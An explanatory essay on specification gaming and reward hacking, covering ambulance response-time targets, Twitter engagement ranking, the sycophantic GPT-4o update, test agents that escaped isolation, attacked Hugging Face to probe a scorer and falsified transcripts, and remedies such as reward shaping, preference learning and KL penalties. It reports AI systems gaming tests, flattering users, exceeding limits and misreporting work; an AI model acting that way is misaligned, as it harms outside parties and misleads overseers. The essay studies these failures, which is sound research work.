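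The better-known cobra story from British India is poorly documented, whereas the Hanoi bounty illustrates the same effect and has archival records behind it.

### Eight minutes for an ambulance

In 1996 the British government set English ambulance services a target of reaching 75 percent of category A calls, those that might be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. Few services met it by the March 2001 deadline. From 2002 the target counted heavily towards a published rating of zero to three stars. A service that reached fewer than 65 percent of these calls in time got no stars, and its chief executive risked losing the job.

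*Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) compared how ambulance services performed on four standards that mattered to different degrees in the ratings. Categories B and C are less urgent calls. The longer time limit was 14 minutes in urban areas and 19 minutes in rural ones.

| Standard | Weight in the star rating | Services meeting it, 2000–01 (of 32) | Services meeting it, 2003–04 (of 31) |
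| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | High | 3 | 22 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes | High | 19 | 21 |
| 95% of category B and C calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Low | 13 | 11 |
| 75% of category B and C calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 |

Reported performance improved most in England, where published star ratings made failure most embarrassing. Wales and Scotland are a rough comparison group because their governments set the same eight-minute target but did not publish star ratings. By the middle of the decade, both countries were reaching fewer than 60 percent of category A calls in time, while England's average was above 75 percent. Auditors checked 471,000 Welsh emergency calls and found that English definitions would have produced only 0.6 percent more category A calls, so differences in definition do not explain the Welsh gap.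 But the Welsh service also had old vehicles and rigid shift patterns, so the ratings may account for only part of the difference.

Some of the English improvement was false. On a chart of response times, the number of calls should fall gradually as the times get longer, with no jump at eight minutes. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) shows such a chart next to one with a sharp spike at eight minutes. Staff had "corrected" slightly longer times to meet the target. Suppose a service receives 1,000 category A calls, reaches 700 within eight minutes, and reaches another 80 during the ninth. If staff record 50 of those 80 as eight minutes, the service reports 75 percent instead of 70, and its chart shows a spike followed by a gap.

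The Commission for Health Improvement, the official inspectorate, looked for such patterns in every English ambulance service. Where the chart showed a break at eight minutes, inspectors used the number of calls recorded in the eighth minute to predict the number in the ninth, then compared the prediction with the actual number. They concluded that about a third of the services had altered times. One service had a spike at every whole minute, but this was caused by careless rounding, not gaming.

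The inspectors estimated that even the most dramatic corrections improved a service's figures by at most 6 percent, while performance had improved by up to 20 percent since 1999, so ambulances really were arriving sooner. The London service, for example, rose from 40 to 75 percent after it reorganised. This target was useful despite the corrections, so Goodhart's law should not be read as a prediction that targets are useless.

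Other kinds of gaming leave no spike. Each service decided which calls belonged in category A, and the share of emergency calls placed there ranged from under 10 percent to over 50. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms put a call in category A only if an ambulance could arrive in time, or changed the category afterwards. The inspectors found hard evidence of this in only one service. In 2006, however, an audit found that six of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had changed calls' categories afterwards. In Wiltshire, auditors found that staff had changed the times of nearly 600 category A calls, up to three years after the inspectorate had identified the service as one of the worst offenders.

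Changing a recorded time is the human counterpart of reward tampering. Some services also reportedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls in eight minutes. That would be gaming without tampering, because the recorded times would be accurate but patients in remote places would wait longer.

The eight-minute target was meant to save lives. Bevan and Hamblin cite a study of Scottish patients whose hearts had stopped and who were reached by ambulance within 14 minutes. Only 6 percent survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that reaching them all within eight minutes would have raised this to between 8 and 10 percent. But the star ratings did not measure survival. A crew that arrived within eight minutes met the target and one that arrived a second later missed it, whether or not the patient lived. Bevan and Hamblin proposed also recording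 how often patients' hearts started beating again. If response times fell but this figure did not rise, there would be reason to check whether the times had been recorded accurately.

Hospital emergency departments had to see patients within four hours, and official figures for 2004–05 put their success at 96 percent. In an independent survey of patients, only 77 percent reported waiting less than four hours. Patients may misremember their waits, but the survey figure had risen from 69 percent two years earlier, so some of the progress was probably real even though the official figures were inflated.

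In the other example, a major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Incident forms filled in by clinical staff showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and Bevan and Hood think this is probably an underestimate. The harm did not appear in the hospital's reported waiting-time figures because they did not include these patients.

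### What Twitter users said they wanted

Social media companies use recommender systems to decide which posts each user sees first. In April 2023 Twitter (now X) ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply, retweet or linger for at least two minutes. Engagement is an easily recorded proxy for what people want to see, but people also linger over posts that annoy them.

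*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured engagement and user satisfaction separately. The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. For each person, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order, without labels showing which list each came from. For each tweet, they rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

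The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations of the ratings for the chronological tweets. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would place the average tweet chosen by the algorithm above about 68 percent of the chronological ones, while a difference of 0.06 would place it above only 52 percent.

| Rating | Algorithm's tweets compared with chronological ones |
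| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had already shown that the algorithm increased the proxy, time spent on the site, compared with a chronological list. Users' stated satisfaction, however, barely changed overall and fell for political tweets. The audit is good evidence of a gap between engagement and what users say they want, but weaker evidence that optimizing for engagement makes things worse, because users still slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall.

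Whether this is a failure depends on whose goal counts. If Twitter's managers wanted only time and attention to sell to advertisers, engagement was close to their goal and the algorithm served it well. Engagement differed from their goal if they wanted to give users a feed that the users would choose on reflection.

Stated preferences are also a proxy. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, Milli and colleagues picked the ten that the person most wanted to see. This list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. It also contained less hostility, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side. Hostile tweets about the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's list. Ranking tweets this way would not help a designer who wanted users to understand their opponents better. The researchers add that half of the small pool came from the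 engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of tweets to choose from might do better.

The chronological list gives this study a comparison group, which most observations of AI systems lack. The comparison is imperfect because an algorithm that suggests accounts to follow gradually changes the chronological list too. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats, and they rated tweets one by one, which people don't normally do while scrolling. The audit also measured reactions to individual tweets on only one occasion. A longer experiment, which changed the ranking on Facebook and Instagram for up to three months, found no significant effect on how people felt about the other political side.

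### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. It explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

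OpenAI trains its chat models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90 percent of the weight, the frank answer's combined score is 0.77 and the flattering answer's is 0.63. If that weight falls to 60 percent, the combined scores become 0.68 and 0.72, so training starts to favour flattery. Neither signal has become less accurate, and each could look useful when tested alone. OpenAI likewise reports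 that the changes in its update had looked beneficial individually.

The company's checks before release missed the problem for different reasons. The model generally did well on standard tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests the company used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who received the update seemed to like it, but the trial relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has just learned to earn thumbs-up ratings should do well on such a trial whether or not it gives better advice, so the trial could not independently check the new reward.

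Experienced staff who talked to the model before its release were the closest thing to an independent check. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, although none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision.

The timing of the feedback may have mattered as well. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone who asks whether to resign in a rage can press thumbs-up on an encouraging answer within seconds, but may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

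Unlike the laboratory studies of sycophancy, this case involved a commercial product and users who relied on it for personal advice. It provides much weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. It didn't publish rates of sycophantic answers before and after the update, or results from a model trained without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. Outsiders can't run that experiment because they don't have the reward signals or know how OpenAI weighted them. Still, OpenAI's admission that it overruled its own testers is easier to believe because the company had little to gain by making it.

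### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified software weakness and return data as proof. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and were meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

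METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the benchmark's scorer worked, rather than looking for the answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained the proof in the intended way, so a stolen answer would not have seemed enough to them. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness could not be exploited.

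OpenAI wanted to know whether its agents could exploit particular weaknesses, and it used a pass from the scorer as the proxy. An agent that tries to get a pass on an impossible task is attempting specification gaming, and one that tries to interfere with the scorer is attempting something close to reward tampering. The break-in is harder to classify because entering another company's systems earned no points. The agents used it to gather information for a later attempt to game the scorer.

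It therefore seems fair to call the whole project attempted specification gaming and the break-in a harmful step within it. That label describes what the agents were after, but not much of the harm. The CoastRunners boat that circled for points never left its game, whereas these agents attacked a company that had no part in the test. Unclear rules might explain why an agent consults a chess engine, but they can't explain much of this attack, because METR found that agents joined it despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

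The numbers show the scale of the incident, but they can't be used to estimate how often agents would do this. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, but they were not independent cases. Agents recruited, instructed and helped one another, so a few early decisions may have drawn in hundreds of others. To estimate how much the impossible tasks contributed, researchers would need to run the same agents on a version of the benchmark with only solvable tasks and see whether a similar project began.

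Even the record of what happened has gaps. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They had far too much to read, so they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they describe these as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that, except where noted, no redaction was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models.

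METR's investigators could read what the agents wrote about their motives, an option inspectors did not have with ambulance crews. Written reasoning is useful evidence of a motive but does not establish where the motive came from. The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training, so it left open whether OpenAI's rewards had encouraged similar behaviour before. The Decoder reports that METR now wants investigators to be able to search a model's training data for such incidents, and to remove parts of the data and see how the model's behaviour changes.

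## Trials of remedies

Developers can respond to gaming by rewriting the reward, by making the system treat the reward as uncertain, by limiting how strongly training optimizes for it, or by repairing the task and its grader. Most of these remedies have reduced gaming in at least one test, though often in a tiny artificial world, and each leaves some way to game the reward.

### Rewriting the reward

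The simulated bicycle of 1998 went round in circles because the agent gained points for approaching the goal and lost none for riding away. A year later, Ng and colleagues identified the shaping rewards that avoid this problem. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which should be higher for states closer to success. When action *a* takes the agent from state *s* to state *s*′, the agent gets an extra reward of

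*F*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. When γ is 1, later rewards count in full.

Suppose a track loops through three states, A, B and C, with potentials of 0, 3 and 6.

| Move | Reward for progress only | Potential-based reward (γ = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A to B | +3 | +3 |
| B to C | +3 | +3 |
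| C back to A | 0 | −6 |
| Whole lap | +6 | 0 |

Discounting doesn't change this. If γ is 0.9, the three moves earn 2.7, 2.4 and −6, and the lap is worth 2.7 + 0.9 × 2.4 − 0.81 × 6, which is again 0. On any route, the potentials of the intermediate states cancel out. If the final state has a potential of zero, only the starting state's potential remains, which is the same for every policy. The extra reward therefore shifts every policy's value by the same amount and cannot change which is best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping reward may make a worse policy score best, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

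The ideal potential for a state is the total reward that the best policy would earn from there, but a designer who already knew that would have little need for training. Ng and colleagues therefore used rough estimates. In one grid, each step carried a penalty of 1 and a move succeeded 80 percent of the time, so they estimated the remaining steps by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8.

This method preserves any flaws in the designer's original reward. If that reward is the CoastRunners score, circling in the lagoon remains the best policy, and good shaping may only help the agent find it sooner.

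Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, used this kind of shaping, and the cleaning robot still gamed its reward. The robot worked on a floor of 25 cells with four units of dirt and a bin. It could carry dirt to the bin one unit at a time or cover it with a rug. The intended goal was to get the dirt into the bin, but the reward came from a sensor that counted cells that did not look dirty. After 500 training episodes, the robot scored 23 out of a possible 24 on the sensor but had put no dirt in the bin.

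Osei then used constrained reinforcement learning, which assigns a penalty to unwanted behaviour and tries to keep that penalty low. The robot lost 2 points each time it covered dirt, and 2 more if it ended an episode still carrying some. After retraining, it scored 23 again, covered no dirt and delivered two of the four units.

Because Osei designed the gap between proxy and goal, the size of the gap is known exactly. Every unit that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or inside the robot, so

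sensor gain = units delivered + units covered or still carried

Osei proved that a sensor gain of four would guarantee at least three deliveries if a hard limit allowed at most one unit to be covered or carried at the end, but did not train a robot with such a limit.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the penalty than it first appears. Half of each training batch for the second robot came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the method, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the first robot. The penalty alone may not have been enough. Osei also says the final robot abandoned no dirt, but its reported cost of 1, with nothing covered, means it finished still carrying a unit. All the training used a single floor plan.

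The larger problem is that Osei knew both tricks in advance. A penalty on rugs and undelivered dirt would not stop a robot that learned to smear mud over the sensor.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Inverse reward design is a method for handling hazards that a designer did not anticipate. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine a designer who builds a robot to reach a target over grass and dirt. She rewards it for getting there quickly and for keeping off the grass. She does not foresee that the robot might meet lava, so her reward gives no sensible value for crossing it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive into it.

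Their robot treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. It assumes that she tested the reward on certain maps and was fairly happy with the results. If *w* is a possible true reward and *w̃* is the one she wrote, the robot assumes that

*P*(*w̃* | *w*) ∝ exp(β*V*)

*V* is the reward that *w* assigns to the behaviour that *w̃* produces on the training maps, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses Bayes' theorem to infer the likely true rewards from the written one.

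Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. Suppose the true value of a lava cell could be −10, 0 or +10. The training maps had no lava, so all three values would have produced the same behaviour there, and the written reward gives no reason to prefer one of them. The robot has to choose between a direct route of six steps, three of them over lava, and a lava-free detour of ten steps. Each step subtracts 1 from the score. If the robot used the average lava value, 0, the direct route would score −6 and the detour −10, so it would take the direct route. With the worst value, −10, the direct route scores −36, so the robot takes the detour.

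In simulation, robots of this kind ran into lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only 50 raw sensor readings per cell. They also avoided a simple form of reward hacking. When two sensors that had always agreed during training gave different readings on new terrain, one "target" and the other "grass", the robots went to a target on which both agreed.

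All the methods did much worse when the designer put a classifier between the sensors and the reward. The classifier could label a cell only as dirt, grass or target, so it sometimes labelled lava as a target. The robot can be cautious about something unfamiliar only if the information it uses to plan its route still shows that the thing is unfamiliar.

Caution also has a drawback, because the robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as it avoids lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that it should ask the designer in such cases. Their method also has to solve a planning problem for each reward it considers, which is slow in anything larger than a grid.

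A deeper weakness of inverse reward design is that it assumes the written reward worked well in training. In CoastRunners, the agent trained on a course that included the lagoon. A robot using this method would work out that the written reward leads to circling on that course and conclude that the designers probably wanted it to circle.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, proposes a simpler way to doubt a reward. The agent keeps several separate estimates of how much each action is worth, and several annotators rate the reward. It then chooses the action with the highest value of

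*J* = μ / (1 + λ(ασ*ₘ* + βσ*ₕ*))

where μ is the average estimate, σ*ₘ* is the disagreement among the agent's own estimates and σ*ₕ* is the disagreement among the annotators. λ sets how strongly disagreement counts, and α and β divide that weight between the two sources. If λ is 2 and α and β are both 0.5, an action worth 8 with an annotator disagreement of 4 scores only 1.6, so the agent prefers an action worth 5 on which everyone agrees.

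The formula works badly for negative values. An action worth −8 with the same disagreement scores −1.6, so the agent would choose it over one that is certainly worth −5. Singha's proof that the score behaves well covers only positive values.

On a grid of 100 cells with three traps, which earned reward but harmed the true objective, the method cut trap visits by 93.6 percent compared with a standard agent. However, the annotators were simulated, and Singha programmed one to give erratic ratings at the traps, so the disagreement marked the places the agent was supposed to avoid. In a smaller grid, the standard agent hit the trap about 16 times. Discounting based only on the agent's own disagreement reduced this to 4, and adding the annotators reduced it to about zero, so the method did not depend entirely on the planted signal.

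An agent can also avoid traps without doing the task. In the smaller grid, the agent's true return was still −4.0, although reaching the goal was worth 10. Singha gives the gap between observed and true return as 3.2, but the reported returns of 9.1 and −4.0 differ by 13.1.

Singha's second set of tests used simulated walking robots. On one of them, standard agents scored around 350, while a reference policy trained to move smoothly scored about 110. Singha treats this gap as a sign of exploitation, but a robot that walked faster would also score higher, so it isn't possible to tell from the scores alone whether the standard agents were gaming.

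Both methods rely on the reward being uncertain where it is wrong. They offer little protection when the evidence is consistent but mistaken, which can easily happen when people judge what they see on a screen.

### Learning the reward from people

A designer who cannot write down a good reward may still recognise good behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, turned this into a practical training method in 2017. People chose between clips one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. If the model gives two clips total rewards of *R*₁ and *R*₂, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

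exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Totals of 3 and 1, for example, give a probability of 88 percent. People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, so the researchers assumed that one choice in ten was random, which lowers the prediction to 84 percent. They also kept collecting comparisons as the agent learned. If the agent found a behavior that the reward model overrated, people could see it in later clips and correct the model.

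In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, so 700 took less than an hour. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent did better than one trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Each result with human judges came from a single training run.

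Training on human comparisons is most useful for behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. A reward function that the researchers spent two hours writing by hand produced a less elegant flip.

The same post describes the simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera instead of grasping an object. The proxy for a grasp was a person's approval of a picture, so the reward model could predict that approval perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour.

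Asking more people would not have helped. If the same camera angle fools nine out of ten evaluators, a thousand extra comparisons will reinforce the same mistake in the reward model. Singha's discounting would not help much either, because people who all see the same misleading picture will mostly agree about it.

OpenAI fixed the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This gave them better evidence without changing the learning method. It worked because somebody noticed the trick and the missing information was easy to add. People judging a long legal argument or a large program may have no similarly simple aid. The thumbs-up ratings that helped make GPT-4o flatter its users had the same weakness.

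### Limiting how far training goes

A developer who cannot perfect the reward can still limit how strongly the system optimises for it. Quantilisation does this by choosing at random from high-scoring options instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. It starts with a trusted source of actions, such as the replies that experienced staff write to customers. The system ranks possible replies from that source by the proxy, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks one at random, weighted by how likely the trusted source is to produce it.

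If a system picks at random from the top-scoring fraction *q* of staff replies, no reply can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. Suppose one staff reply in a million contains a phrase that fools the grader and harms the customer. A system that picks from the top 1 percent will send such a reply at most once in 10,000 times, while one that searches for the highest score will send it every time if it finds it. This limit holds even if the designer doesn't know what the harmful reply looks like.

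The guarantee is weaker for common faults. If one staff reply in a hundred flatters the customer, and flattery scores highest, the top 1 percent could consist entirely of flattery. The guarantee also weakens quickly over long tasks. An agent that picks from the top half of its options at each of 20 steps can make a particular sequence of actions about a million times (2²⁰) as likely. Choosing among whole plans would avoid this, but it would require a trusted source of such plans.

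A more common way to limit optimisation is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a trusted policy. The usual penalty for language models is based on the KL divergence, which offers no guarantee when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Laidlaw and co-authors, in their work on correlated proxies, use the chi-squared divergence instead. If the trusted policy gives an outcome with probability *Q* and the new policy gives it with probability *P*, the divergence is

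χ² = Σ (*P* − *Q*)² / *Q*

Because the chi-squared divergence divides by *Q*, it grows very large when a rare outcome becomes fairly common. Raising the frequency of a one-in-a-million answer to one in a hundred produces a KL divergence of only about 0.08 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100.

This measure leads to a guarantee. Measure the proxy and the true reward in standard deviations from the trusted policy's average, and let *r* be the correlation between them under that policy, where *r* is positive. The proxy then equals *r* times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error, whose standard deviation is √(1 − *r*²). A new policy at divergence χ² can raise the average error by at most √((1 − *r*²)χ²). Whatever is left of the proxy's gain must come from the true reward, so

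true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)) / *r*

If the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.8, a policy that gains 1 on the proxy at a divergence of 1 must raise the true reward by at least 0.5. At a divergence of 4, the lower limit for the same proxy gain is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

To use this bound, a developer has to know the correlation and estimate how often each policy visits each situation, both of which are hard in a large environment. The trusted policy also has to be a good one, because the penalty does little to discourage gaming if that policy already games the task sometimes.

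A survey by Wang and colleagues describes several related techniques. Some keep the policy's outputs close to the kinds the reward model was trained on, some cap very high rewards, and some stop training when warning signs appear inside the reward model. Wang and colleagues point out that optimising less does not fix an unreliable reward. Weaker optimisation may miss a loophole, but it also misses some of the real improvement.

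MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), a method from 2025, limits how far ahead an agent learns to plan. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, so an agent can learn to set up a trick well in advance. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for an overseer's judgement of whether it was a good step towards the goal. The overseer may consider long-term effects in making that judgement.

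Spock, the dolphin at Marine World, pushed a loose paper bag back behind a pipe, which earned nothing at the time but kept the bag in place for later trips. If the push made ten more fish possible, ordinary reinforcement learning would give it some credit for all ten. Under MONA, the push would earn nothing unless the trainer saw it and approved, which is unlikely.

MONA would not have stopped Spock from tearing the paper, because each scrap earned a fish immediately. It also depends on the overseer's approval, which a system can game as the simulated hand did. And it removes good surprises along with bad ones. If a Go program had been trained this way with overseers who were experts and thought Move 37 was a mistake, it would have learned not to play it.

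### Repairing tasks and graders

The most direct remedy is to fix the loophole. This can close that loophole completely, but another may remain. After OpenAI stopped its hide-and-seek agents from running off the edge of the world, the agents learned to ride on boxes. Charles Ofria changed his test for digital organisms twice before he found one that they could not evade.

Developers can also improve the instructions they give language-model agents. In ImpossibleBench, letting GPT-5 flag a faulty task for a human reduced its gaming by 83 percent. In CheatBench, adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt reduced gaming by 94 percent for GPT-6 Astra but only 21 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

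The two words reduced GPT-6 Astra's gaming by about the same proportion as Singha's method reduced trap visits. The tasks are too different for the figures to show which remedy is better, but a developer should try the words first. However, a model that ignores an instruction can still use the loophole. An option to stop helps because it gives a model that cannot do the task honestly an alternative to gaming it.

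Graders can also check more of the work. If a grader looks only at the final answers to multiple-choice questions with four options, a model that guesses gets a quarter of the available reward on average. If the grader also checks each step, a guess with no reasoning gets nothing, although convincing made-up reasoning might still pass. Wang and colleagues describe several ways to build such graders, including separate scores for separate qualities, checklists written for each task, and reward models trained on people's judgements of individual steps. All of them make the proxy more detailed, so fewer kinds of bad work get the same score as good work.

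A developer can also retrain the grader as the model changes, as Christiano and colleagues did with fresh clips. This is riskier when another model supplies the judgements, because both models may come to miss the same errors. Wang and colleagues cite work in which models that generated their own rewards often failed to become reliable graders without some human preference data. One response is to keep training the grader to catch the model's latest exploits.

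### Cost and scale

In 2021 Rudner and Toner judged that the available methods were either too difficult to implement or too expensive for many systems, and that neither human feedback nor inverse reward design could guarantee a correct specification. The criticism about difficulty and expense is now weaker for human feedback, which has become a standard way to train large language models. The main evidence for inverse reward design still comes from small grid worlds.

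The remedies have different requirements and drawbacks. Potential-based shaping needs only a rough estimate of progress and very little computing. Inverse reward design needs a great deal of planning for each decision about what the designer meant. Preference learning needs people's time, though in the 2017 experiments people judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did. Harder work is likely to take longer to judge, because a person can compare two backflips in a few seconds but may need hours to compare two large programs. MONA needs an overseer who can judge each step well, and it loses any good strategy that the overseer fails to recognise. Penalties and early stopping can lose some true reward that further training would have gained.

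Developers have tried preference learning, KL penalties, clearer instructions and options to stop on large language models. They have also tried inoculation prompting, with mixed results. Osei's penalty and Singha's discounting have so far been tested only in small simulations. Those tests avoid the hardest part of the problem, because Osei could list every trick the robot could use and Singha knew where the traps were. A company that trains a coding agent on thousands of tasks has neither advantage, and it may not find out that a grader is faulty until the agent has learned to exploit it.

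## Arguments about more capable AI

Most of the AI systems described so far did little damage by gaming their tasks. Many researchers expect that to change as AI becomes more capable. Their argument has four premises: people cannot fully specify what they want, stronger search finds more loopholes, gaming becomes harder to notice, and mistakes by powerful systems are harder to undo. Some of these premises have far more evidence than others.

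### Goals with something missing

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear war. Its programmers would have to train it on a war game, because enough real wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the game's rules for victory differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything the country cared about, including its survival. Wiener compared this to stories in which magic grants wishes literally, such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

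The computer scientist Stuart Russell argued in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that if a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those others, the result may be very bad.

Suppose a hospital has 40 nurses for three wards, and a program assigns them to minimise waiting times on two of the wards. Each extra nurse on those two wards shortens the waits a little, so the plan with the best score leaves no nurses on the third. A weak program that tries a few small changes might move only two or three nurses away, while a thorough one would empty the ward of nurses. The objective also leaves out the colour of the curtains, but changing that wouldn't shorten the waits. Russell's "often" is important because a system pushes a neglected variable to an extreme when doing so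 frees up something that improves the score.

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of learning rewards from human comparisons, was more concerned in *What failure looks like* (2019) with goals that nobody can measure quickly. A campaign can use trial and error to find messages that persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to find out whether electing her would help create the society he wants. Similarly, reported crimes are easier to count than actual crimes, and a person's stated satisfaction is easier to record than whether they live a good life.

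Many cases show directly that designers leave things out of the goals they specify, from the boat that never finished its race to the chatbot that flattered its users. These cases don't show that every goal is hard to specify, and the goal of chess is easy to specify. The claim that broad goals such as a good society can never be fully specified is a plausible extrapolation.

### Understanding what people mean

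One objection is that stories about genies no longer fit the technology. A chatbot asked how to get rid of mice in an attic doesn't suggest burning down the house. Language models have learned a lot from human writing about what people want, so a designer may not need to list every variable that matters.

The usual reply is that a system can understand an intention without acting on it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that arranged Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually met friends in restaurants. It may have learned to book restaurants rather than whatever Alice prefers. During the pandemic, it could know that she wants a video call and still try to talk her into going to a restaurant, even by giving her false information about vaccines.

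That example is hypothetical, but models have behaved similarly in tests. In CheatBench, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's files and then opened one. Models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute often did not say their own cheating was wrong, though that could also reflect poor understanding.

The objection still has some merit. Adding "Don't cheat!" to the prompt greatly reduced cheating by several CheatBench agents, which could only work if they had some idea of what cheating is. That remedy wasn't available for the CoastRunners boat. But a model that understands people well can also predict what will satisfy a grader, so better understanding could make gaming either rarer or more skilful.

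### Does stronger search find more loopholes?

Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between measurable and hard-to-measure goals because it can try a huge number of strategies. Experiments partly support this. Larger networks ended up with lower true reward in five of the nine cases that Pan and colleagues studied.

A more recent test separates a model's ability from the amount of searching around it. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 complete programs, ranging from a small tool that reads data files to an operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which mostly checked features one at a time. A second, hidden set made the program use the same features together, as the written specification required. The researchers define the reward hacking gap as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate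 on the hidden ones.

Almost all the agents did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models did better on the hidden tests, so they had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, but even the strongest had a gap.

The gap measures more than gaming, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that capability reduces gaming. In a typical failure, an agent built a database that handled each type of query correctly but could not combine them. It passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues accept that this was not deliberate, and a programmer struggling to do the job properly might produce the same thing. Deliberate exploits were rare. The result is good evidence that stronger models write better programs, but much weaker evidence about what they do when they notice a loophole.

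One of the rare exploits shows the effect additional search can have. OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It worked inside AIDE, a search program that produces many versions and favours the one with the highest visible score.

| Version | Length | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
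| Genuine compiler | 7,900 lines | 53% | 43% |
| Table of stored answers | 2,900 lines | 97% | 0% |

Codex wrote the genuine compiler first. Later in the same run, it used an existing compiler to get the right outputs for the visible tests and stored them in a table, which AIDE selected. If the search had stopped earlier, the user would have received a partly working compiler instead of a useless one.

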